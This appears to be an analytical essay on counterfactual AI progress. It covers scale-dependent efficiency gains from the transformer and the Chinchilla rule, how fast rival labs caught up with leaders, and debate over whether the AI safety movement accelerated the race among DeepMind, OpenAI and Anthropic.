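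These small differences compound as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the transformer's remaining avoidable loss and about 14 per cent of the LSTM's. When a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold to match it, because 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) is about 24. The transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. That advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Neither the gap between the modern and retro transformers nor the benefit of AdamW over SGD changed much with scale.

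The other change whose value grew was DeepMind's 2022 correction to OpenAI's scaling advice, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model that demonstrated it. A developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text under OpenAI's rule, but would roughly triple both under the Chinchilla rule.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed DeepMind's scaling law was correct and used it to calculate the loss of a model sized by OpenAI's rule. They then calculated how much less compute a model sized by DeepMind's law would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives these values.

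| Compute of the model sized by OpenAI's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | About 18 |

The mistake did little harm while models were small, which may be why it lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that finding it required a series of very expensive training runs. The gain from correcting it is also hard to attribute. We can describe it as DeepMind's contribution or as the recovery of what was lost by following OpenAI's mistaken recommendation, and the number is the same either way. The calculation assumes that developers had been following OpenAI's rule, though some may have been doing worse.

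### How two ideas get 88 per cent

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule. Everything else gave a gain of about 2.6-fold, roughly the product of 1.3-fold for the four smaller changes and twofold for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. They took the twofold figure from other people's experiments.

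The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two big changes account for 88 per cent of it:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 = (5.86 + 1.31) ÷ 8.12 = 0.88

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. If we subtracted instead, the shares would depend on which gain we counted first. Counted first, the transformer raises efficiency from 1 to 352, an increase of 351. The last gain, which is only 2.6-fold, then raises efficiency from about 1,300 to 3,360, so it looks like a much bigger contribution than the transformer.

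| Method | Transformer | Chinchilla rule | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, transformer first and everything else last | 10% | 28% | 61% |
| Subtraction, everything else first and transformer last | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Logarithms, any order | 72% | 16% | 12% |

Logarithms remove this problem, but they also make a shortfall look smaller. The 3,360-fold gain is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that the experiments set out to explain, but its logarithm is 81 per cent as large. The 22,000-fold figure was a doubtful extrapolation, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that an important invention is missing.

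The shares also depend on the baseline. If we start from the retro transformer of 2017 instead of the LSTM, the total gain is about 9.5-fold, of which the Chinchilla rule accounts for 58 per cent and the transformer for none. The choice of baseline can even make methods appear to improve when they haven't. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, their methods would still seem to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the same series of models improved by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

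This challenges the idea that a steady stream of inventions made language models more efficient, since two changes may have mattered more than all the others combined. But the transformer improved efficiency less than eightfold in the smallest experiments, even with later improvements included, and its gain reached the hundreds only because firms kept buying chips. Google's researchers deserve credit for the design, but they share credit for much of the 352-fold gain with whoever paid for the larger training runs. A university group with a small budget gained far less from the same design.

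Forethought, a research organisation, tried to separate the two contributions using figures from the first version. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. The 13-month figure assumes that a 155-fold gain took eight years. Gundlach has since spread the same gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which makes the doubling time about 18 months.

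### Tiny models and frontier models

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Its experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, or below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while its conclusions reach as far as 10²³, as Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Even the 29-fold figure may be partly extrapolated, because on the published curve an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ operations to reach a loss of 4.4. Ho had an interest in defending his estimate, but he also conceded that the new results were good evidence that some methods gain more at larger scales.

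The ranking of the innovations is much more secure than the size of the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two big changes still accounted for most of it. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold and the transformer's part at 725-fold, both about twice the current figures, but the combined share of the two changes was 89 per cent, almost the same as now.

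Mixture of experts could change the shares more. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain from it at any scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. Replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 lowers the combined share of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule from 88 to about 76 per cent. But some of the improvements behind the higher estimates came after 2023, so this correction matters more for recent models than for the period in the study.

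Small experiments can also miss an innovation's main purpose. Some methods keep a training run stable on thousands of chips or let a model handle very long texts. Removing one of these from a model with 3.6 million parameters may not make it perform worse, but a frontier run might be impossible without it.

### Better data

The experiments compared models trained on the same text, so they can't show what better text contributed. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took seven published recipes for building a model, from 2019 to 2025, and seven public collections of text from the same years. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. For models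 trained with 10¹⁹ operations, they found a 12-fold gain from newer data and 3.7-fold from newer recipes.

This doesn't contradict the findings about the transformer, because all seven recipes already used transformers. The measures also differ. Modern datasets leave out a lot of junk and favour educational pages, which are especially useful for answering test questions but may help less with predicting ordinary text.

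Patel and Han concluded that the gains from data and recipes were mostly independent, because adding their separate effects predicted the test scores well. However, the gains do not simply multiply when measured in compute. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall among the parts of a transformer. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering probably helps small models most, since large ones have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

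In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach argues that people also confuse the quality of data with how developers use it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on a small collection of text about ten times. Collecting more text of the same quality would have made the training more efficient. He guesses that better quality alone, for a fixed amount of text, made training two to four times as efficient over the following years.

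He also compared his results with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using the same data and eight chips. The winning entries imply a gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, close to the 1.58-fold he had calculated from his experiments for models of about that size. But for 2019 to 2023, his experiments predict a total gain of only 2.85-fold, compared with 6.8-fold from the contest. He thinks he may have missed some innovations. The contest began only in 2024, so the 6.8-fold figure assumes that progress had been steady since 2019. Some of the winners' techniques also work only on small models.

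None of these experiments covers post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a language model into an assistant or teach it to reason. Ho notes that AI systems had recently improved a great deal without much growth in training compute. A transformer advantage that grows with compute does not easily explain this, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. Forethought expects that training models to reason also works better at larger scales, but nobody has measured this as cleanly as the difference between transformers and LSTMs.

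### What would have replaced the transformer?

An ablation compares a system with the same system minus one part. A historical counterfactual must also include what people would have used instead. The 352-fold figure applies to a world in which developers in 2023 had enormous budgets but still used the LSTM of 2017, which is hard to imagine.

Gundlach and colleagues gave the LSTM a fair chance by the standards of its time. They copied most of their settings from some of the best LSTMs of 2017 and turned off dropout, which helps little when a model has plenty of text to train on. In one of their models, turning it off reduced the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they left out designs developed after 2018, including xLSTM, a new version that Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, helped design. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM outperforms transformers given the same compute. It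 needs less compute to process long passages, so a developer can use more parameters for the same total compute. The LSTM therefore had a lot of room for improvement, though the designers of xLSTM could learn from seven years of work on transformers.

Forethought doubts that the transformer could have stayed undiscovered for long. As budgets grew, even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have overlooked it, but in 2017 a lab with little compute might have seen a modest improvement and moved on. This argument is persuasive if somebody was going to try the design. It also suggests that spending on compute makes individual inventors easier to replace, since an idea is easier to notice when its advantage is larger.

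We can convert the measured gain into a rough counterfactual delay. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the growth of frontier training compute at 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, developers who had nothing better than the 2017 LSTM would have needed about four more years to make up a 352-fold disadvantage. If they had meanwhile found other improvements that gave a tenfold gain, the delay would have been about two and a half years. If somebody had published a transformer in 2018, the delay would have been a year or less.

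These figures assume that spending would have grown just as fast without the transformer. It might not have, because each additional dollar of compute improves an LSTM less than it improves a transformer. LSTMs also process text one word at a time, which makes it harder to spread the work over many chips, and a count of operations does not capture this. Both problems would have made the delay longer.

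## How quickly rivals caught up with a leading firm

The estimates for a world without the transformer depend on curves fitted to small experiments. A simpler method is to compare dates, as we did for attention. If a firm's nearest rival reached the same milestone L months later, removing the firm might have delayed that milestone by about L months.

This works only if the rival would have finished on the same date without the leader. Suppose the leader finishes in month 0 and the rival in month 12. L is then 12 months in every row of this table, but the counterfactual delay varies.

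| How the leader's success affected the rival | When the rival would have finished without the leader | Counterfactual delay |
|---|---|---|
| It had no effect | Month 12 | 12 months |
| The rival copied the method and saved 18 months | Month 30 | 30 months |
| The rival put its own project aside for 9 months | Month 3 | 3 months |

In general,

counterfactual delay = L + time the rival saved by following − time the rival lost by being beaten

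AI firms read each other's papers, try each other's products and hire each other's staff, so L is usually an underestimate. When there are several rivals, the relevant one is whichever would have finished first without the leader, which isn't always the one that came second.

### How other labs matched GPT-3

In 2022, Ben Cottier studied nine language models, including GPT-3, and summarised the results in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 of about the same quality, and let other researchers download it on request.

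Even the seven-month figure depends on which dates we compare. Cottier thinks OpenAI finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, and DeepMind didn't publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained, about October 2019 | Gopher trained, December 2020 | 14 months |
| GPT-3 published, May 2020 | Gopher trained, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3 published, May 2020 | Gopher published, December 2021 | 19 months |

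The first row is the fairest comparison of what the two labs could do, but at the time outsiders could see only the third.

DeepMind was also following OpenAI to some extent. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, text and computers to build a model like GPT-3, but were not convinced that it would be so useful or that larger models would keep improving predictably. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 added an "organizational push".

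Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind and Google about six months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. Adding this to the 14 months between the two training runs gives a delay of about 20 months (range 15 to 32) if they had not known about it. He also estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. His three methods gave dates 2, 12 and 25 months after the actual one, too wide a spread for his weighted average of 11 months to be very reliable.

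Compute was the main obstacle for everyone else, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, and that Meta spent only about $6 million two years later, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. He thinks computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries for a typical project of this kind.

EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to copy GPT-3 with free computing from a cloud company but produced a model only about a ninth of the size. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's published settings saved the group about a month, and that the lack of public training code delayed it by about two.

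The richest labs learned from OpenAI's publication that the project was worth doing. Publication saved poorer labs a few months' work, but most of them still couldn't afford the project. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 experts, but his figures for time saved are estimates based on judgement.

### Short leads since 2024

Epoch AI has measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index, whose public version draws on more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

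The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but the lead often passed from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then o1 took over, so the firm led for 194 days in total. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led again from April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. Seven weeks is a reasonable guide to what we would lose by removing one model, but a poor one for removing a firm.

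Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that one edition of the index put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the data that Epoch published with its comparison of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds models or benchmarks, and it counts a model as the new leader if it beats the previous top score by any amount.

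Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a few months behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap was six months.

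The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress, which suggests that four months understates the open models' lag. The real gap may also be larger than public scores show, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open, have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

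The gap also varies by skill. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese firm Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both claims can be true, because a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still be worse at hacking.

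None of these lags shows how long the followers would have taken without the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's method would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A follower that depended entirely on the leader could therefore stay four or five months behind indefinitely, and its lag would measure only how long copying takes.

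### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat the full version of o1 on five of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. R1 came out 130 days after the previews, but only 34 days after 17 December, the date Epoch uses for the full o1. OpenAI's lead in research was probably longer than either gap, since the press reported on a supposed forerunner called Q* in November 2023.

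Americans soon accused DeepSeek of copying. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained its models on output from OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. DeepSeek's researchers responded during peer review of their R1 paper, which Nature published that September. They told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

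Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's admission that some of the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI models. DeepSeek denied including them on purpose, which is a fairly narrow denial.

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its recipe worked well enough without them. That is good evidence that DeepSeek could have built R1 without OpenAI's output, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did so. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which left less to copy.

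The accusations grew more specific in February 2026. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions to collect its models' output. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both accusers compete with DeepSeek, and exchanges with Claude can't show whether R1 learned from o1.

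DeepSeek's earlier publications are better evidence of independent work. R1 learned mainly by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek had published one of the main techniques for this, group relative policy optimization, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so DeepSeek was already working along similar lines.

But o1 showed that such work could succeed. *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first one did. Several labs followed o1 within months, some using several times less training compute. If o1 made DeepSeek more confident or more hurried, the counterfactual delay was longer than 130 days, even if DeepSeek copied nothing. A delay of many years is still unlikely, because DeepSeek had a head start on the technique.

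### The release of ChatGPT

Catch-up times are harder to interpret when a rival has built something but not released it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. In March 2023, it said in a statement of its views on safety that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it.

Google announced LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, in May 2021, but let only small numbers of outsiders try it. Two of its creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google that year and opened a public chatbot service, Character.AI, in September 2022. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a small start-up did.

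OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who interviewed current and former employees for the Atlantic in 2023, reported that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT, which was based on an older model, after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Claude helped bring about ChatGPT's launch before any member of the public had used Claude.

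ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 did little to advance the technology, since Claude, LaMDA and GPT-4 already existed. It probably let people use such a product a few months sooner. GPT-4 and Claude both came out on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. But Anthropic said it was now willing to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, so ChatGPT may have brought Claude's release forward. GPT-4 would presumably still have arrived in March if OpenAI had merely skipped the November launch, but if OpenAI had not existed, Anthropic might have kept Claude private for much longer.

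The effect on investment and urgency was probably larger. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI labs that April. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, although the two companies had reportedly been discussing more funding in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

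*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the American ban on exporting the most powerful AI chips and the release of ChatGPT a month later as two shocks to China. Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China, and labs scrambled to produce their own models. The commentators' question suggests that ChatGPT was the main reason for the rush, though the ban gave Chinese firms a separate reason to worry about depending on the United States.

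The time rivals took to catch up can't measure this urgency, because they were all reacting to the same launch. GPT-4 would probably have caused similar alarm in the spring of 2023. If so, OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 started the rush earlier by about as much time as it brought forward the product.

### Deaths and departures

To estimate how much individuals matter, economists have studied unexpected deaths. A heart attack or a plane crash usually has nothing to do with economic growth, whereas a president often loses office because the economy is already in trouble. In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after 57 national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents.

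Some of those leaders had helped their economies and others had harmed them, so the average change in growth could have been zero even if leaders mattered a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth shifted unusually far in either direction. They found that it did, mostly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang used the same idea in 2010 to study the deaths of 112 star scientists. They compared the stars' co-authors with similar scientists who had not lost a collaborator:

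effect of the death = change in output of the star's co-authors − change in output of the comparison group

After a star scientist died, the quality-adjusted output of their co-authors fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. In 2019 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen looked at whole fields after 452 such deaths. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Studying only the collaborators would have missed this gain.

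Staff moves between AI labs are weaker evidence because people choose when to leave, often when the firm is already changing. They also take what they know to a competitor. If a lab falls behind a rival that hired its best researcher, the cause may be her absence from the lab or her work for the rival.

Anthropic's founding shows how hard it is to attribute a firm's lead to particular people. Its founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research; Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper; and Jared Kaplan, first author on the scaling-laws paper. OpenAI went on to build GPT-4, which led for nearly a year. OpenAI could make progress without the founders of Anthropic, but it still had their methods and many staff who knew how to use them. Microsoft was also paying for much more compute. Nobody knows how good GPT-4 would have been if those founders had stayed.

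Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead after 352 days. Several of the people behind it had learned to build large language models at OpenAI, and Anthropic itself might not have existed without OpenAI. The 352 days are therefore a poor estimate of how much later a model as capable as GPT-4 would have arrived if OpenAI had never existed.

Courts examine some staff moves, but only to decide whether someone broke the law, which is a narrower question than historians ask. In September 2025 Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information with them, including source code for its chatbot, Grok. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the case in February 2026 and the next in June, this time without letting xAI try again. She said xAI had failed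 to show that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate xAI's secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him.

The ruling leaves open the possibility that OpenAI learned from the people it hired. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any files, and California law generally allows him to work for a competitor.

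## Arguments about whether the AI safety movement sped up the race

Many of the people who moved between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic feared that advanced AI might kill everyone. They belonged, some more closely than others, to the AI safety movement, the researchers, writers and funders who have organised around catastrophic risks from AI since the 2000s. Some of the movement's critics, and some of its members, think its warnings helped create all three companies and so sped up the development of advanced AI.

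The best-known version of this argument comes from inside the movement. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) explains the decision to close a shared office in Berkeley, California, for people working on risks from AI. In it, Oliver Habryka wrote that ideas about alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of the three labs. He said the same of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and of the overlapping community of rationalists around the forum LessWrong. He felt that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", but was very uncertain whether the world would be better without the labs.

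Habryka had spent almost ten years building these communities, so he had little reason to want this to be true. But he was writing soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had given effective altruists a lot of money. He admitted that part of his gloom came from feeling alienated as the people around him became more professional.

Sam Altman agreed that the movement had sped up the race, and he seemed pleased about it. In February 2023 he tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the movement's founders, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman may partly have been teasing him, since Yudkowsky wanted companies to stop trying to build AGI.

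*EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists. It argued that talk of doomsday would put national security officials in charge of AI, and that they would not slow it down. That argument could hold even if the movement had nothing to do with founding any company.

### The links to the three labs

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, but later decided that doing so would be extremely dangerous. The investor Peter Thiel supported the institute's yearly conference, where Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010 while they were setting up DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose fund became their first big investor.

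Neither Legg nor Hassabis needed Yudkowsky to interest him in AI. Legg had written his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, had wanted to build AI since his teens. But they lacked money. Legg later told the journalist Cade Metz that they needed somebody "crazy enough to fund an AGI company", and few such people existed in 2010. The movement's main contribution to DeepMind was probably introducing its founders to an investor, and we don't know how long they would have taken to find another.

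Elon Musk was worried about AI before Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that, in the usual story, frightened him into founding OpenAI. Musk had discussed the dangers of AI with Hassabis in 2012 and invested in DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, he also tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind before Google could. Google bought it in January 2014, months before the book came out. The book may still have strengthened his worry. He recommended it in August 2014, in a tweet calling AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes".

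The evidence for Bostrom's influence on Altman is better. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Three months later he emailed Musk to suggest the project that became OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI was already more than a year old, so the grant doesn't explain its founding. The grant was also less than a quarter of what Musk and other donors gave the non-profit in total. The foundation mainly wanted a seat on OpenAI's board, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, took it.

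The grant may have mattered more as an endorsement that made OpenAI look like a good place for safety-minded people to work. One defender of the grant guessed on the Effective Altruism Forum that safety-minded people working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but thought most of them would have worked there without the grant.

Anthropic has the clearest connection to the safety movement. Its founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer and major funder of AI safety research, led its first investment round in 2021, and FTX led the second in 2022. Without the movement, Anthropic would have lacked its early money and probably much of its reason to exist. But when it was founded, GPT-3 was already public and Google was working on similar models.

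The founders' earlier work at OpenAI may therefore have had a larger effect on speed. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao writes that Dario Amodei became interested in language models because he wanted a system that could discuss human values and learn from people's responses. He then pushed for OpenAI to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, although some colleagues wanted to go gradually. He argued that OpenAI should get well ahead and then hold the model back while it worked on safety.

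Concern about safety seems to have affected what OpenAI built, not only how it described its work. But Hao also reports that Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile and Altman wanted to take the biggest risk he could. OpenAI might have trained GPT-3 even if no one had made the safety argument for it.

### Six criteria for a counterfactual

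We can't add up these links to work out how much the race would have been delayed without the movement. To estimate that, we have to imagine a world without the movement, and it is easy to imagine one that suits our argument. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki 2020) discusses six criteria that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in 1996 for judging such counterfactuals.

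| Criterion | Requirement | Application to the safety movement |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify what changes and which outcome matters | Remove one writer, or everyone who worried about AI? |
| Logical consistency | The assumptions must fit the change and one another | If markets would have replaced OpenAI, would they also have replaced Yudkowsky? |
| Historical consistency | Change as few known facts as possible | Keep Google, graphics chips and AlexNet |
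| Theoretical consistency | Use well-established theories | How do investors respond to an unproven technology? |
| Statistical consistency | Use well-established statistical patterns | How quickly do rivals usually follow a new product? |
| Projectability | The assumptions must have consequences that we can check elsewhere | Did labs outside the movement pursue general AI later? |

Tetlock and Belkin call historical consistency the minimal-rewrite rule. It rules out counterfactuals such as Napoleon having missiles. Virmajoki thinks the rule is too strict, because a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. He accepts that such a change is harder to assess, since there are no similar historical cases to compare it with.

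It is easy to make inconsistent assumptions in a counterfactual without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. He assumed, among other things, that engineers would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early should also predict railways. Virmajoki replies that we can suppose there were no railways without changing our theories of invention or explaining why nobody built any.

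Virmajoki gives the example of finding no oatmeal in his kitchen at breakfast. If he had forgotten to go shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if his children had eaten the oatmeal, he would have eaten bread instead. He recommends imagining that only the oatmeal is missing.

The equivalent for the safety movement is to imagine that Yudkowsky chose another career. There would still have been Bostrom, Legg and the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper on machines that design better machines, and somebody else might have organised a similar movement. A world in which nobody ever found such arguments persuasive is much further from ours, and we know much less about it.

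### Would the race have started anyway?

Habryka's claim is unclear because he doesn't say exactly who "we" are or how large the effect was. In the discussion that followed, he gave about a 3 per cent chance that the movement had brought powerful AI forward by more than ten years. Another participant thought the expected speed-up was about five years. Someone else thought that even a ten-year head start in research would have brought powerful AI forward by less than four years, because cheaper chips would have let latecomers catch up quickly.

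In October 2022 Habryka wrote that people worried about AI were responsible for a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it. That doesn't prove they sped it up much, since other people might have done the same work. He also considered whether the movement had attracted people who were unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas. If so, some of them would probably have gone into AI without it. Sutskever, for example, was training neural networks with Geoffrey Hinton long before OpenAI existed.

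The usual reply to Habryka is that commercial rivals would have appeared anyway. That scenario is close to what happened. Google had a deep learning group by 2011, and its researchers published the transformer in 2017 to improve translation. The safety movement had little to do with either. A profitable technology usually attracts competitors, though investors may have needed a different sales pitch from the one that persuaded Musk.

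Short catch-up times seem to support this reply, but some of the rivals were also connected to the movement. Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of scaling up language models. Without the movement, there might have been no memo from Irving, and perhaps no DeepMind. We therefore can't infer from the seven-month gap how long a lab outside the movement would have taken.

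Hao thinks other companies were far from ready to do what OpenAI did. Jeff Dean could not persuade Google's leaders to pool their computing for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without saying exactly what it would be good for.

This supports a delay of more than a few months. But Google announced PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Google clearly had the people and chips to build such a model, though PaLM doesn't show when the company would have done so on its own, because Google had already seen GPT-3. Large language models might have arrived a few years later without the movement, but a delay of several decades is hard to believe.

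David Manheim, who works on AI policy and risk, describes a more detailed alternative in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Researchers still develop AlexNet and the transformer, but investment grows more slowly. The public learns about language models in the spring of 2025, roughly two and a half years after the actual release of ChatGPT, and thinks of them as dull office software.

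In the story, hobbyists and large companies notice that bigger models work much better. By the beginning of 2027, companies are spending billions on training, with better chips than earlier developers had. Progress mostly catches up with AI 2027, a well-known forecast of very rapid advances. Nobody has spent years worrying about loss of control, so companies respond to accidents with dashboards and small fixes. The counterfactual delay shrinks from years to almost nothing, and the later systems are less safe.

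Manheim says that "none of this is evidence". He wants to show that people who blame the movement are also telling a story, in which a world without the movement would have had more time to solve problems that nobody would have raised.

But his version changes a great deal. Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also never become worried, and European regulators help push ASML, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, into licensing its technology to other firms. The regulators' action has little to do with the safety movement, but it makes chips more plentiful just when companies in the story need them, so some of the sudden acceleration comes from this extra change to history.

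The rest of Manheim's argument depends on a hardware overhang, in which chips improve for years before anyone uses them to train very large models, so the first company to try can make a big jump. Demand from video games would have kept graphics chips improving. But the AI boom has also paid for new chips and factories, so a world with less AI investment should have worse hardware. Manheim therefore can't assume both that the boom started several years later and that all the chips it paid for were still available by the same date. Elster made a similar objection to Fogel.

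### The disputed effect of human feedback

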